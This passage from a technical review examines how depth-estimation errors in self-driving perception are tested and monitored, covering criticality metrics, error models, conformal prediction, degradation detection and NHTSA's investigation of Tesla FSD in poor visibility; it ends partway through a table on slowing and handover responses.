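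*SpaceDrive* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for other planners that show how misleading an open-loop score can be. AD-MLP plans from the car's own recent movement. On the nuScenes driving dataset, its paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's, closer than those of UniAD, a camera-based planner, at 0.46 metres. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive's 220 short simulated routes, UniAD succeeded on 16% and AD-MLP on none. Drivers mostly carry on as they were, so a planner can score well on a recording while using little information about the road ahead.

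Closed-loop tests also have limitations. Rendered images may not trigger the failures that real rain or glass would, and simulated drivers may make more room than real ones. Li and colleagues note that the result also depends on how the steering and speed controllers are tuned. A collision count doesn't identify the cause, so the tester needs a second run in which the planner receives the true distances.

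### How hard the car would have to brake or steer

A quicker way to screen errors needs neither a planner nor a simulator. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* takes each missed or phantom object in a recording and calculates the effort needed to avoid it. When the object keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

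where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which the paper sets at 0.3 seconds. Three metrics follow:

- Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest deceleration required at any moment while the software misses a real object. This calculation also allows for the object's own acceleration.
- False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average deceleration that a phantom demands, multiplied by the time it lasts. The result is in metres per second.
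- Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is 2Δy/T², where Δy is the sideways distance the car must move to clear the object and T is the time left for steering.

Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 100 km/h doesn't detect a stationary car until it is 60 metres away. The MDR is 7.5 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. Steering past the stationary car means moving 2.3 metres sideways in about 1.9 seconds, which takes a lateral acceleration of only 1.3 m/s². Steering is much easier than braking in this case, provided the next lane is empty.

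The paper applied the metrics to three detection and tracking systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion combines lidar with cameras. The table gives the results for cars on nuScenes. The last two columns add up the scores of all the errors.

| System | Missed cars | Phantom cars | Total MDR | Total FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 36,239 | 7,550 m/s² | 60,242 m/s |
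| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 40,172 | 8,247 m/s² | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 3,440 | 9,766 m/s² | 4,723 m/s |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but its total FSR was 50% higher because its phantoms required more braking in total. On Argoverse 2, the order of the two systems reversed. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but missed the most cars on nuScenes, so a single combined score would hide this trade-off. Across the systems and datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical event.

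One recorded scene shows the effect of persistence. A phantom that lasted 24 frames and required 1.46 m/s² had an FSR of 17.5 m/s. Another lasted three frames and required 6.4 m/s², but its FSR was only 9.5 m/s. A single-frame test would rank them in the opposite order.

### What the effort scores leave out

The metrics depend heavily on a preliminary check for possible collisions. The check ignores lanes and treats a collision as possible whenever the areas two vehicles could reach within five seconds at moderate acceleration overlap. Roughly 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical on nuScenes were more than 1.75 metres to the side of the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres. A stricter check, which extrapolates a single path for each vehicle, cut the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47. Neither figure is an estimate of how many misses were dangerous, and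 the paper recommends the metrics only for screening.

FSR isn't a real loss of speed either. The highest value in the results is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, because the formula keeps adding braking demand as if the car never slowed down. The formula also averages the demand over only the frames that require braking, then multiplies by the phantom's whole lifetime. A phantom that lasts ten seconds but requires braking at 2 m/s² for only one of them has an FSR of 20 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

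MDR has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how long an error lasts. Missing a nearby car for one frame can score as highly as missing it for three seconds, although a tracker would fill in the single missed frame.

The paper treats a detection as correct if its centre is within 2 metres of the real object's, which creates a further problem for stereo. With the example rig, a disparity error of only 0.4 pixels shifts the estimated position of an object 50 metres away by 2 metres. A slightly larger error would count as a missed car plus a phantom, and the MDR would be the same as if the network had detected nothing. To score stereo errors, a tester should feed the estimated distance into the braking formula and compare the result with the deceleration that the true distance requires.

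Older measures such as time to collision apply to any pair of vehicles and don't distinguish a missed object from a phantom. They also overlook some events, since 42% of the 3,237 missed objects with an MDR above 3 m/s² never had a time to collision below two seconds. FSR adds less, mainly duration, since its ranking of phantoms correlates at 0.89 with that of a plain deceleration measure. PKL, an earlier planner-centred metric, measures how far perception errors change a planned trajectory. This is closer to actual driving, but the result isn't in physical units.

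### Perception error models

To find out what the planner would do, the tester has to run it with errors in its input. A perception error model makes this cheap by replacing the cameras and the network in the simulator. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, write it as

PEM(W) = W + ε

where W is the true state of the world, such as the distance to the van, and ε is a randomly drawn error. The simulator needs no realistic images, so it can run thousands of approaches quickly.

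The model is accurate only if its distribution for ε is accurate. Suppose the disparity error has a standard deviation of 0.1 pixels in clear weather and 1 pixel in fog, and fog makes up 2% of the recordings. A single normal distribution fitted to all the recordings would have a standard deviation of 0.17 pixels. Simulated errors would then exceed one pixel less than once in a hundred million frames, whereas errors in the recordings do so about six times in a thousand, nearly always in fog. The model therefore needs separate distributions for each condition, as well as for each distance range and object type.

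The simulator also has to reproduce the timing of perception errors. If it draws a new independent error for every frame, the tracker will average most of the error away, and the simulated car will look safer than the real one.

### When a following car stays stable

Yan and colleagues used an error model to prove under what conditions a car following another stays under control. In the model, the perception system sometimes misses the car ahead, and random noise disturbs its measurements. The misses start and stop at random, at fixed average rates, so they form a Markov chain. The noise is Gaussian and independent from one moment to the next.

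Let x contain the errors in the gap and in the relative speed, and let i stand for the state of perception, either working or missing the car. The following system is stable if a positive definite matrix P(i) exists for each state such that

A(i)ᵀP(i) + P(i)A(i) + Σⱼ qᵢⱼP(j) < 0

Here A(i) describes how x changes under the controller in state i, qᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from state i to state j, and "< 0" means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. The matrices P(i) define a weighted size for the error, and this size must tend to shrink in every state, accounting for possible switches but ignoring new noise.

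If the condition holds, the long-run average of the squared error has a limit:

E[xᵀx] ≤ γ₃c₁ / (γ₁γ₂)

The term c₁ measures how much noise passes through the controller, and γ₁ measures how quickly the error shrinks. γ₂ and γ₃ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrices P(i). The limit rises with more noise and falls when the error shrinks faster.

A simplified case with a single error shows why the length of a miss matters. Suppose the error shrinks at a rate of 1 per second while perception works and grows at 0.5 per second during a miss. The condition then becomes

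0.5·M < W·(1 − M)

where M is the average length of a miss and W the average time between misses, both in seconds. With misses of 0.25 seconds and 2 seconds between them, the left side is 0.125 and the right side 1.5, so the condition holds. If misses last one second and come 8 seconds apart, perception still fails 11% of the time, but the right side is zero and the condition fails. Longer gaps between misses wouldn't help.

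In simulations, the researchers compared a controller designed with their method with three common types of controller. When misses occurred 11% of the time and the car ahead held a constant speed, all four kept control. When misses occurred 43% of the time and the car ahead kept changing speed, the new controller kept its distance, but the other three lost control and collisions occurred within seconds.

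The result is a useful design tool for conditions that the engineer has measured. Under distribution shift, its assumptions are doubtful:

- **Known error rates.** The proof requires the miss rates and noise levels in advance. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that weather, traffic and light can change them. If a new place doubles all the noise, the limit on the squared error quadruples.
- **Constant noise.** Stereo depth noise grows with the square of the distance, so one value can't describe a whole approach.
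- **Misses without memory.** In the model, a miss that has lasted two seconds is as likely to end in the next moment as one that has just begun. A network that fails on a plain white trailer may go on failing until the view changes.
- **Partial misses.** During a miss, the simulated controller loses the gap but still receives the relative speed. If a stereo network gives a van the depth of the wall behind it, the speed is that of the wall too.
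- **No bias.** The analysis leaves out constant errors, which the researchers list as future work.

Omitting bias matters most for a single camera. If its distance estimates are all 25% too large, a car that tries to stay 30 metres behind another will follow smoothly at a steady 24 metres, which leaves too little room to stop.

### Telling the planner how uncertain perception is

A planner can leave more room around an object if it receives an estimate of how uncertain the perception output is. Shah and colleagues tested this idea in closed loop on nuPlan, a planning benchmark with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. They studied uncertainty about an object's class, for instance whether it is a cyclist or a pedestrian, but not uncertainty about depth.

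HAICU and Trajectron++ are prediction networks of nearly the same design, but only HAICU receives the probability of each class. Both output a spread of possible future positions, and the same planner keeps the car out of the area that has a chosen probability of containing the other vehicle. A third version assumes that everything keeps its present speed. The table gives each version's average error at the end of its best forecast and its overall driving score, where 1 is perfect.

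| Prediction method | Position error after 8 s | Score, planning 3 s ahead | Score, planning 8 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 12.4 m | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 10.2 m | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant speed | 9.1 m | 0.70 | 0.72 |

HAICU's predicted positions at eight seconds were the least accurate, but it had the best driving score. Shah and colleagues conclude that a realistic spread of predictions matters more to this kind of planner than the accuracy of the best one. That is plausible, but the result isn't evidence for passing class uncertainty to the planner, because nuPlan doesn't supply class probabilities and HAICU couldn't use them in the driving tests. Any advantage must come from its training. HAICU's lead over the constant-speed version is also small relative to the statistical uncertainty of about 0.04 in each score.

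The researchers also scaled the predicted variance up and down before passing it to the planner. Cutting HAICU's variance to a quarter raised the car's progress along its route from 60% to 70% of the human driver's, but lowered the time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Increasing the variance fivefold reduced the overall score from 0.73 to 0.64. Planning can therefore get worse when uncertainty estimates are either too large or too small.

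The same approach could work for depth, but the stated uncertainty would have to stay accurate in new conditions. Suppose the network outputs a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for a car 50 metres away, and the planner leaves a margin of two standard deviations, or 1 metre. The estimated distance will then be too long by more than the margin in 2% of cases. If fog raises the true standard deviation to 2.5 metres and the network still outputs 0.5, that figure rises to 34%. A larger margin in each frame doesn't protect against a shared bias unless the uncertainty includes that bias.

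### Why surviving 5% noise proves little

SpaceDrive is an end-to-end planner, a single trained system that turns images into a planned path. It combines a vision-language model with distances from a separate single-image depth network. Li and colleagues tested its sensitivity to depth errors by making every depth 5% too large or too small, or by adding 5% random noise. With these errors in both training and testing, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose from 1.80 metres to between 1.83 and 1.86. With noise in testing alone, it stayed at 1.80 metres, though the paper gives the noise level as 5% in its text and 2.5% in its results.

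Li and colleagues conclude that SpaceDrive is robust to inaccurate depth, but their test was too mild to support that for braking. At the 78 metres of the braking example, a 5% depth error is 3.9 metres, so even a simple planner with a 5-metre margin would stop in time. Real errors can be much larger, such as the 25.6% average for the zero-shot scene flow model before its scale was corrected.

The form of the noise also matters. Random errors spread over the whole image tend to cancel out, and a uniform 5% shift leaves the shape of the scene intact. A stereo network that reports the depth of the background behind a glass barrier, instead of the barrier itself, gets one object badly wrong and the rest right. That error may be the only one that matters to the planner, even if it covers less than 1% of the image.

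The score may also be insensitive to distance. Li and colleagues replaced the depth network, which gives distances in metres, with Depth Anything V2, which they class as a relative depth model, and the path error fell slightly, from 1.80 to 1.76 metres. The planner may therefore have hardly needed accurate distances on these recordings. Other measures changed more than the path error. When depths were 5% too short, the share of planned positions outside the drivable area rose from 4.2% to 5.2%.

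The noise test was also open-loop, so a slightly late reaction could not bring the car closer to an obstacle in the next frame. SpaceDrive's closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive did not include added depth noise.

### Modular and end-to-end planners

In a modular system, the planner receives a list of obstacles with positions and speeds, so a tester can move one van by 5 metres, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the car still stops. But the list leaves out information. A planner that receives only "van at 56 metres" can't account for the fact that half the van's pixels were doubtful.

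End-to-end planners keep more of that information and may compensate for a bad distance by recognising the scene. Li and colleagues suggest this explains SpaceDrive's stable results. But these planners give the tester fewer places to inject an error. SpaceDrive takes depth as an input, so the tester can alter it directly. *PHYSWAM* (2026) describes a model that generates future video, depth and the car's movement together. Changing its depth map afterwards wouldn't change the plan, so the tester has to alter the camera images. A correct depth map also doesn't prove that the plan relied on the correct distance.

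*PHYSWAM* offers some evidence that depth and driving improve together. During training, the software uses the generated movement to place the generated depth points in space, then compares them with lidar points. Training without this comparison raised the average depth error two seconds ahead from 17.5% to 19.3%, and lowered the closed-loop score on HUGSIM, a simulator that supplied no training data, from 35.5 to 33.4. The comparison trains the movement as well as the depth, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also didn't test how the car responds to injected depth errors.

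These experiments don't establish that either design is safer. A modular planner is easier to assess than an end-to-end one, because the tester can trace a collision to a particular wrong distance. Current end-to-end planners also fail often enough that failures from other causes could hide the effect of depth errors. SpaceDrive's best version succeeded on 55% of the Bench2Drive routes, and the highest figure among the planners that Li and colleagues list is 73%.

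### Replaying real errors

None of these five studies tests a planner in closed loop on recorded failures of a stereo or scene flow network. A carmaker that wants to use such a network has to run that experiment itself, and it can use the failures recorded in the earlier tests.

1. **Record the errors in sequence.** For every approach in the weather and geometry tests, log the signed disparity error of the obstacle in each frame, whether the software missed it, the true distance, the type of object and the condition. For a scene flow network, log the error in closing speed too.

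2. **Replay whole sequences.** The simulator should add the errors to the true positions in their original order, before the tracker. It should match them to the simulated car by distance, because that car will brake at different moments from the recorded one. It should also replay the errors in pixels and convert them to metres at the simulated car's distance, because an error in metres recorded far away would exaggerate the danger close up.

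3. **Run each scene three times.** In one run the planner receives the true positions, in another the recorded errors, and in the third the same errors in random order. Collisions that occur even with the true positions are not due to perception. The difference between the recorded and shuffled runs shows how much harm comes from persistence.

4. **Count the outcomes separately for each condition.** The table uses limits from the severity scale in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*.

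| Outcome | When to count it |
|---|---|
| Collision | The car touches anything (record the speed of impact) |
| Near miss | The car avoids contact but brakes at more than 6 m/s², or the time to collision falls below 1 second |
| Needless braking | The car loses more than 1 m/s when the true scene requires no braking |

5. **Repeat with less favourable settings.** Lower the grip for wet roads, add the longest processing delay measured on the car's computer, and change the behaviour of the traffic behind. Phantom braking that is harmless on an empty road may cause a collision in a queue.

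6. **Check the worst cases with the complete system.** Replay can't show how the network's errors would change if the car swerved and saw the obstacle from another angle. The tester should therefore repeat a sample of the worst sequences on a track, with the real cameras and software. For an end-to-end planner without a list of obstacles, this step and closed-loop tests with altered images have to replace the replay.

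However often the simulator replays 20 recorded approaches in fog, the tester still has only 20 samples of what fog does to the network.

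## Detecting unreliable estimates while driving

Tests can't include every fog bank, glass wall or bent camera bracket, so the car also needs degradation detection. This function identifies when perception has become unreliable, then warns the driver or changes how the car drives. The true distances aren't known while driving, so it relies on indirect signs, each of which reveals some failures but misses others.

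### Signs within the stereo pair

The left-right check matches the two images in both directions. Suppose the network gives a point in column 600 of the left image a disparity of 10 pixels, which puts its match in column 590 of the right image. The software then runs the network again to get disparities for the right image. If the matching point in column 590 also has a disparity of about 10, the two estimates are consistent, but if it has a disparity of 14, at least one estimate is wrong. The check detects points that only one camera can see and areas behind a drop on one lens. On the Orin NX, the second run would raise the delay of Lite Any Stereo V2, size M, from about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

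Another sign is a wide spread in the cost volume's weights over the candidate disparities, which means that several candidates fit. For the earlier pixel on the edge of a van, with half the weight at 40 pixels and half at 8, the standard deviation is 16 pixels. A clear match might have a standard deviation below 1. But the false match on the earlier gate, with 95% of the weight, would look almost as certain as a true one. FoundationStereo's refinement also changes the first estimate, so the original spread may be a poor guide to the reliability of the final one.

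### Learned uncertainty and ensembles

A network can learn to predict the size of its own error. It outputs an extra number σ for each pixel, and training minimises

|d − d*|/σ + ln σ

where d is the estimated disparity and d* the true one. A large σ shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the total is lowest when σ equals the average error for pixels of that kind. Nothing in the formula ties σ to the error on kinds of pixels that were absent from the training data.

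An ensemble is a group of networks trained with different random starts or different data. Their estimates tend to be similar on familiar images and to scatter on unfamiliar ones. A Bayesian neural network produces a similar scatter from one network by drawing its weights at random for each run. Either method multiplies the computing time. Five runs of size M would take half a second on the Orin NX, which is the whole delay in the braking example. Networks that share training data or a teacher can also make the same mistake, so their estimates may not scatter when they are wrong.

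### Signs from the images and other sensors

Image-quality checks measure contrast, sharpness, saturated pixels and differences in brightness between the cameras. They can reveal fog or glare before any obstacle comes into view. However, they don't measure depth error, so they may raise a false alarm at a grey tunnel wall and miss the incorrect depth caused by a sharp reflection in a mirrored building.

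Comparing stereo with monocular depth can reveal depth errors caused by a mirror. The software fits the unknown scale and offset of the monocular output to the stereo disparities, then looks for regions that disagree. This comparison misses the error when one of the stereo cameras has turned out of alignment, because the turn shifts every disparity by about the same amount and the fitted offset absorbs the shift. The comparison is also weaker if the stereo network uses features from the same monocular network.

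Radar and lidar measure distance directly. A radar accurate to a metre would reveal the 10.6-metre error in the braking example. But radar returns from pedestrians are weak, and lidar is less reliable in fog and around glass, so a missing return doesn't prove that the road is clear.

An engineer can check the coverage by starting from known failures.

| Failure | Signs likely to reveal it | Signs likely to miss it |
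|---|---|---|
| Fog or glare | Image quality, spread of the weights | Left-right check, where a monocular prior fills the gaps in both runs |
| Drop on one lens | Left-right check, difference in sharpness between the images | Radar, unless an obstacle lies behind the drop |
| One-bar mismatch on a gate | Radar, lidar, a distance that shrinks faster than the wheels turn | Left-right check, image quality |
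| Mirrored wall | Monocular depth, if the wall's frame is in view | Left-right check, spread of the weights, image quality |
| Camera turned by 0.02 degrees | Radar or lidar, averaged over many objects | Every sign that uses only the images |

### Intervals with a guarantee

A spread of 2 pixels is not a probability. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to put an interval around a new estimate, with a stated chance of containing the truth. For the distance to an obstacle, it works as follows:

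1. The engineer records the size of the disparity error once in each of n approaches with known true distances.
2. The engineer sorts the errors and takes the k-th smallest, q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted share of misses.
3. On the road, the software reports the estimated disparity plus or minus q.

With 199 approaches and α at 5%, k is 190. The interval then contains the true disparity with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the network and however its errors are distributed. The only condition is that the new approach is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 200 errors are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 190.

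Counting frames instead of approaches would break the condition, and so does a change in the weather.

### Calibrated in clear weather, used in rain

Suppose the errors in clear weather follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 pixels. A 95% interval then extends 0.39 pixels on either side of the estimate. On the example rig, a depth estimate of 78.2 metres has an interval of 73.7 to 83.3 metres. If the planner always assumes the obstacle is at the near end, the obstacle is closer than that in 2.5% of approaches.

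Suppose rain triples the standard deviation to 0.6 pixels. The software still reports a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.39 pixels, but the interval contains the true disparity only 49% of the time. In 26% of approaches, the obstacle is closer than the near end of the interval. Tripling is a plausible assumption, since rain raised FoundationStereo's D1 on DrivingStereo to about seven times its value in cloudy weather.

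Averaging over all weather hides the low coverage in rain. If rain makes up 5% of approaches, overall coverage is still 93%. Calibrating on that mixture widens the interval to ±0.44 pixels and restores overall coverage to 95%, which meets the guarantee. But coverage is 97% in clear weather and only 54% in rain, so the guarantee is of little use to someone driving in the rain.

The simplest of several statistical corrections is to calibrate separately for rain. The interval for the same obstacle then runs from 66 to 96 metres, which reflects the real uncertainty but makes the planner brake much earlier. The engineer needs at least 19 rainy approaches, because with fewer the formula requires a larger error than any in the sample. The car must also detect the rain, and the rain must resemble that in the calibration drives.

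Weighted conformal prediction keeps all the calibration drives but gives more weight to those that resemble current conditions. It assumes that similar images have similar errors during calibration and under current conditions. If the car is driving in rain and only ten of the 199 approaches were rainy, nearly all the weight falls on those ten, which are too few for a 95% interval.

Adaptive conformal inference changes α after each result:

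α_new = α_old + γ(α_target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the truth fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ at 0.01 and both values of α at 5%, one miss lowers α to 4.05% and widens the next interval. This method keeps the long-run miss rate close to the target even when conditions change, but it doesn't protect the first few approaches in the rain. It also needs the true distance after each estimate. For a stationary obstacle, the car could measure again at 20 metres, where an error of 0.6 pixels changes the distance by only half a metre, but by then it may already be braking hard.

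### When the views agree and are wrong

A car could also compare its distance estimates from successive frames. Agreement between them is reassuring only if their errors are independent. In *ERA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how independent such errors are for a robot that searches buildings for objects. The robot uses a network called Depth Anything 3 to predict distances from a single camera.

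The average depth error was 9.9%. In the median frame, a single factor applied to the whole depth map accounted for 72% of the error. Most of the error therefore makes the whole scene too large or too small without distorting its shape. Errors from camera positions 18 to 50 centimetres apart had a correlation of 0.87. Averaging two errors of equal size with correlation ρ leaves √((1 + ρ)/2) of the original error. Averaging therefore removes 29% of the error when the two are independent, but only 3% when their correlation is 0.87, as Huang and colleagues also report. If every pair of views had this correlation, averaging even an unlimited number of them would remove only 7%.

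Agreement was still useful for finding gross errors. The software rejected pixels with low confidence and pixels that conflicted with the previous view. In the median frame, 99.96% of the pixels it kept were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, compared with 76.3% of those it rejected for conflicting with the previous view. A factor of 1.25 is a loose standard for a car, however, because an obstacle 78 metres away could appear to be 97 metres away and still meet it.

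The correlation formula and the warning about errors shared by all views apply to any camera. A turned stereo camera is the extreme case of such errors. Depth estimates from a single camera are also likely to share a scale error on the road, because correcting the scale removed much of the scene flow model's depth error on KITTI.

The measured values probably don't carry over to driving. The robot looked at stationary rooms up to 5 metres deep, and the simulator supplied exact camera positions. At 100 km/h, a car moves 2.8 metres between frames, so its consecutive views differ more than the robot's, and their errors may be less correlated. On the object the robot was approaching, the error stayed at about 4% of the distance. At 78 metres, that would be an error of 3 metres, but nobody has shown that the percentage holds outdoors.

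Replacing a robot's depth sensor with predicted depth cut the success rate of one navigation system from 68.2% to 10.8%, largely because false obstacles closed off its map. Deleting obstacles when later views showed free space, and sending the robot to new viewpoints when it was stuck, raised the rate to 61.7%. This remedy would be dangerous on a road. A car might delete a real glass barrier from its map because a later view through the glass showed free space, and it can't wander about in search of a better view.

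### Correcting the estimate

Software can also change a doubtful estimate instead of raising an alarm. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tried this in a simulator with a car that keeps its lane while following another vehicle. One network detected the vehicle and another detected the lane markings, but a simulated depth camera supplied the distances, so the experiment didn't test learned depth.

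Before the tests, the researchers collected about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states in 20 kinds of weather. A state includes the gap to the vehicle ahead and the position in the lane. They trained a Bayesian neural network to output, for each estimate, a set of true states that could have produced it. While the car drives, software picks the riskiest state in the set and gives it to the controller. For example, if the estimated gap is 30 metres and the set runs from 22 to 34 metres, the car drives as if the gap were 22 metres.

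The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, giving 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With ordinary perception, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane in 45, all of them in fog or rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%), and the car took on average 2.8% longer to complete them than with perfect perception.

The results varied with the steering controller, although perception was the same. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. The overall success rate of 73% therefore depends on both perception and the controller, and a carmaker couldn't apply it to a different car.

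Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under certain assumptions:

- **A safe controller.** The car must be safe when perception is perfect.
- **A complete set.** The set must always contain the true state. In test data it did so 91.2% of the time, and the researchers trace the 12 remaining failures to this gap.
- **A ranking of risk.** Any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one.
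- **Known conditions.** Experts must list the weather and other factors that affect perception.

The assumption that the set of possibilities is complete is the weakest one under distribution shift. The Bayesian network receives the estimated positions but not the image, so it outputs the same possibilities for a 30-metre estimate in fog and in sunshine. The risk ranking also leaves out the traffic behind the car, which matters if the car brakes hard for a 22-metre gap when the real gap is 34 metres.

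### Tesla's degradation detection

The best-documented failures of degradation detection on public roads come from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. Its crashes show how a monitor can fail, but they are not evidence about the accuracy of the networks compared earlier, because FSD is not a published stereo or scene flow model.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility, and closed the first phase on 18 March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. Seven of the nine came from mandatory crash reports or the news media, and none came from owners' complaints to the agency. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* adds that the agency was checking whether six more crashes were related.

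Tesla introduced its degradation detection in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed other crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

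The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would probably not have changed the other six. The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes* reports that the agency's concern extends to the latest version. In March, however, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

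The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also lacked a count of how often FSD encountered glare or fog without crashing.

Tesla says drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays Reuters. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company also said its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. That may be true for glare, but light that fog or dust has scattered carries little information about the obstacle, however precisely the sensor counts the photons.

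In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which focuses on whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the case covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this step typically precedes a recall.

### The July 2026 request and later developments

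In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to answer its questions. The agency asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, such as "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. The agency notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was beyond its limits or that they had to intervene.

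NHTSA also asks about two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It requests the size of their training sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the thresholds for an alarm. These questions suggest that both versions are trained classifiers. If so, distribution shift can affect the monitor as well as the system it checks.

By November 2026, neither Tesla nor the agency appeared to have published an answer, and there was no news of a related recall or of the case closing. Meanwhile, in September, Tesla began releasing a version of the software that can take control from a driver who is about to crash. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) notes that the company has not said how often this should happen or how it will handle false positives.

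On 13 October a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed his account, or that poor visibility played a part.

Version 15 followed in November. Tesla claims that a new image encoder improves its rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* notes that the company gave no absolute figures. The release also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in some faster driving modes, so drivers could take longer to respond to an alert.

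### Evidence for a monitor

The July letter is a good starting point for specifying a test, but it sets no pass marks. The limits below come from the earlier braking examples at 100 km/h.

| Measurement that NHTSA requested | What to record for stereo or scene flow | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Greatest distance at which the obstacle's error stays within the braking limit | 83 m on a dry road, 115 m on a wet one |
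| Accuracy of relative speed in the same conditions | Signed error in closing speed at each distance | 2.3 m/s too low, for a car ahead at 60 km/h |
| Time from when the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it | Delay from a marked point on the track | Short enough for the chosen response |
| Time from recognition to alert, and from alert to disengagement | Logged times for each approach | At least as long as the driver needs between alert and disengagement |
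| Counts of correct alarms, missed failures, false alarms and correct silence | The same counts, separately for each condition | Set by the maker, with the alarm threshold stated |

NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. For a stereo monitor, the answer should include the failures in the earlier table that the monitor cannot detect from its signs.

Testers should measure the monitor's miss rate only on approaches where the depth estimate was unsafe. Suppose the network fails in 1% of foggy approaches and the monitor fails to detect fog in 5% of them. If these errors were independent, a network failure would go undetected in 0.05% of foggy approaches. But the network and the monitor may fail on the same images, for instance when fog removes the texture from a white van but leaves the rest of the scene clear. If the monitor misses 60% of the network's failures, they go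 undetected in 0.6% of foggy approaches, twelve times as many.

### Warning time and false alarms

Requiring more evidence before a monitor raises an alarm reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond. Suppose a monitor produces one score a second and raises an alarm when the score is more than two standard deviations above its average in good conditions. A single score then exceeds the threshold 2.3% of the time in good conditions. If poor visibility raises the average by three standard deviations, that rises to 84%. The last column assumes that an alarm is useful only in the first four seconds of poor visibility.

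| High scores needed for an alarm | Earliest alarm | Distance travelled at 100 km/h | False alarms per hour | Failures without a useful alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 28 m | 82 | 0.06% |
| 2 in a row | 2 s | 56 m | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3 in a row | 3 s | 83 m | 0.04 | 31% |

If real failures occur once in 50 hours of driving, the middle setting produces about 93 false alarms for each real one, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The strictest setting reduces this to about two false alarms for each real one, but it misses nearly a third of the failures. The calculation also assumes that successive scores are independent, but a long shadow or a low sun can keep the score high for a minute, so waiting removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

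A monitor that separates good conditions from bad ones more clearly reduces both false alarms and missed failures. Moving the threshold or waiting longer reduces one but increases the other. Tesla was asked in the July letter to describe any such trade-off from changes meant to reduce false braking. An assessor should likewise ask the maker how missed failures changed before counting a fall in false alarms as an improvement.

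The maker can ease the trade-off by matching the car's response to the strength of the evidence. After one high score, the car could stop accelerating and leave a larger gap, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It would sound an alert after two high scores and begin to stop only after more than two.

### Slowing, handing over and stopping

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h enters a dust cloud in which its depth estimates are reliable only up to 40 metres. With the usual half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², it can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 69 km/h or less. The table compares the responses, assuming that a driver needs four seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over.

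| Response | Time and distance | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 69 km/h at 2 m/s² | 4.3 s, 102 m | The car is too fast for its reliable range until it has slowed |
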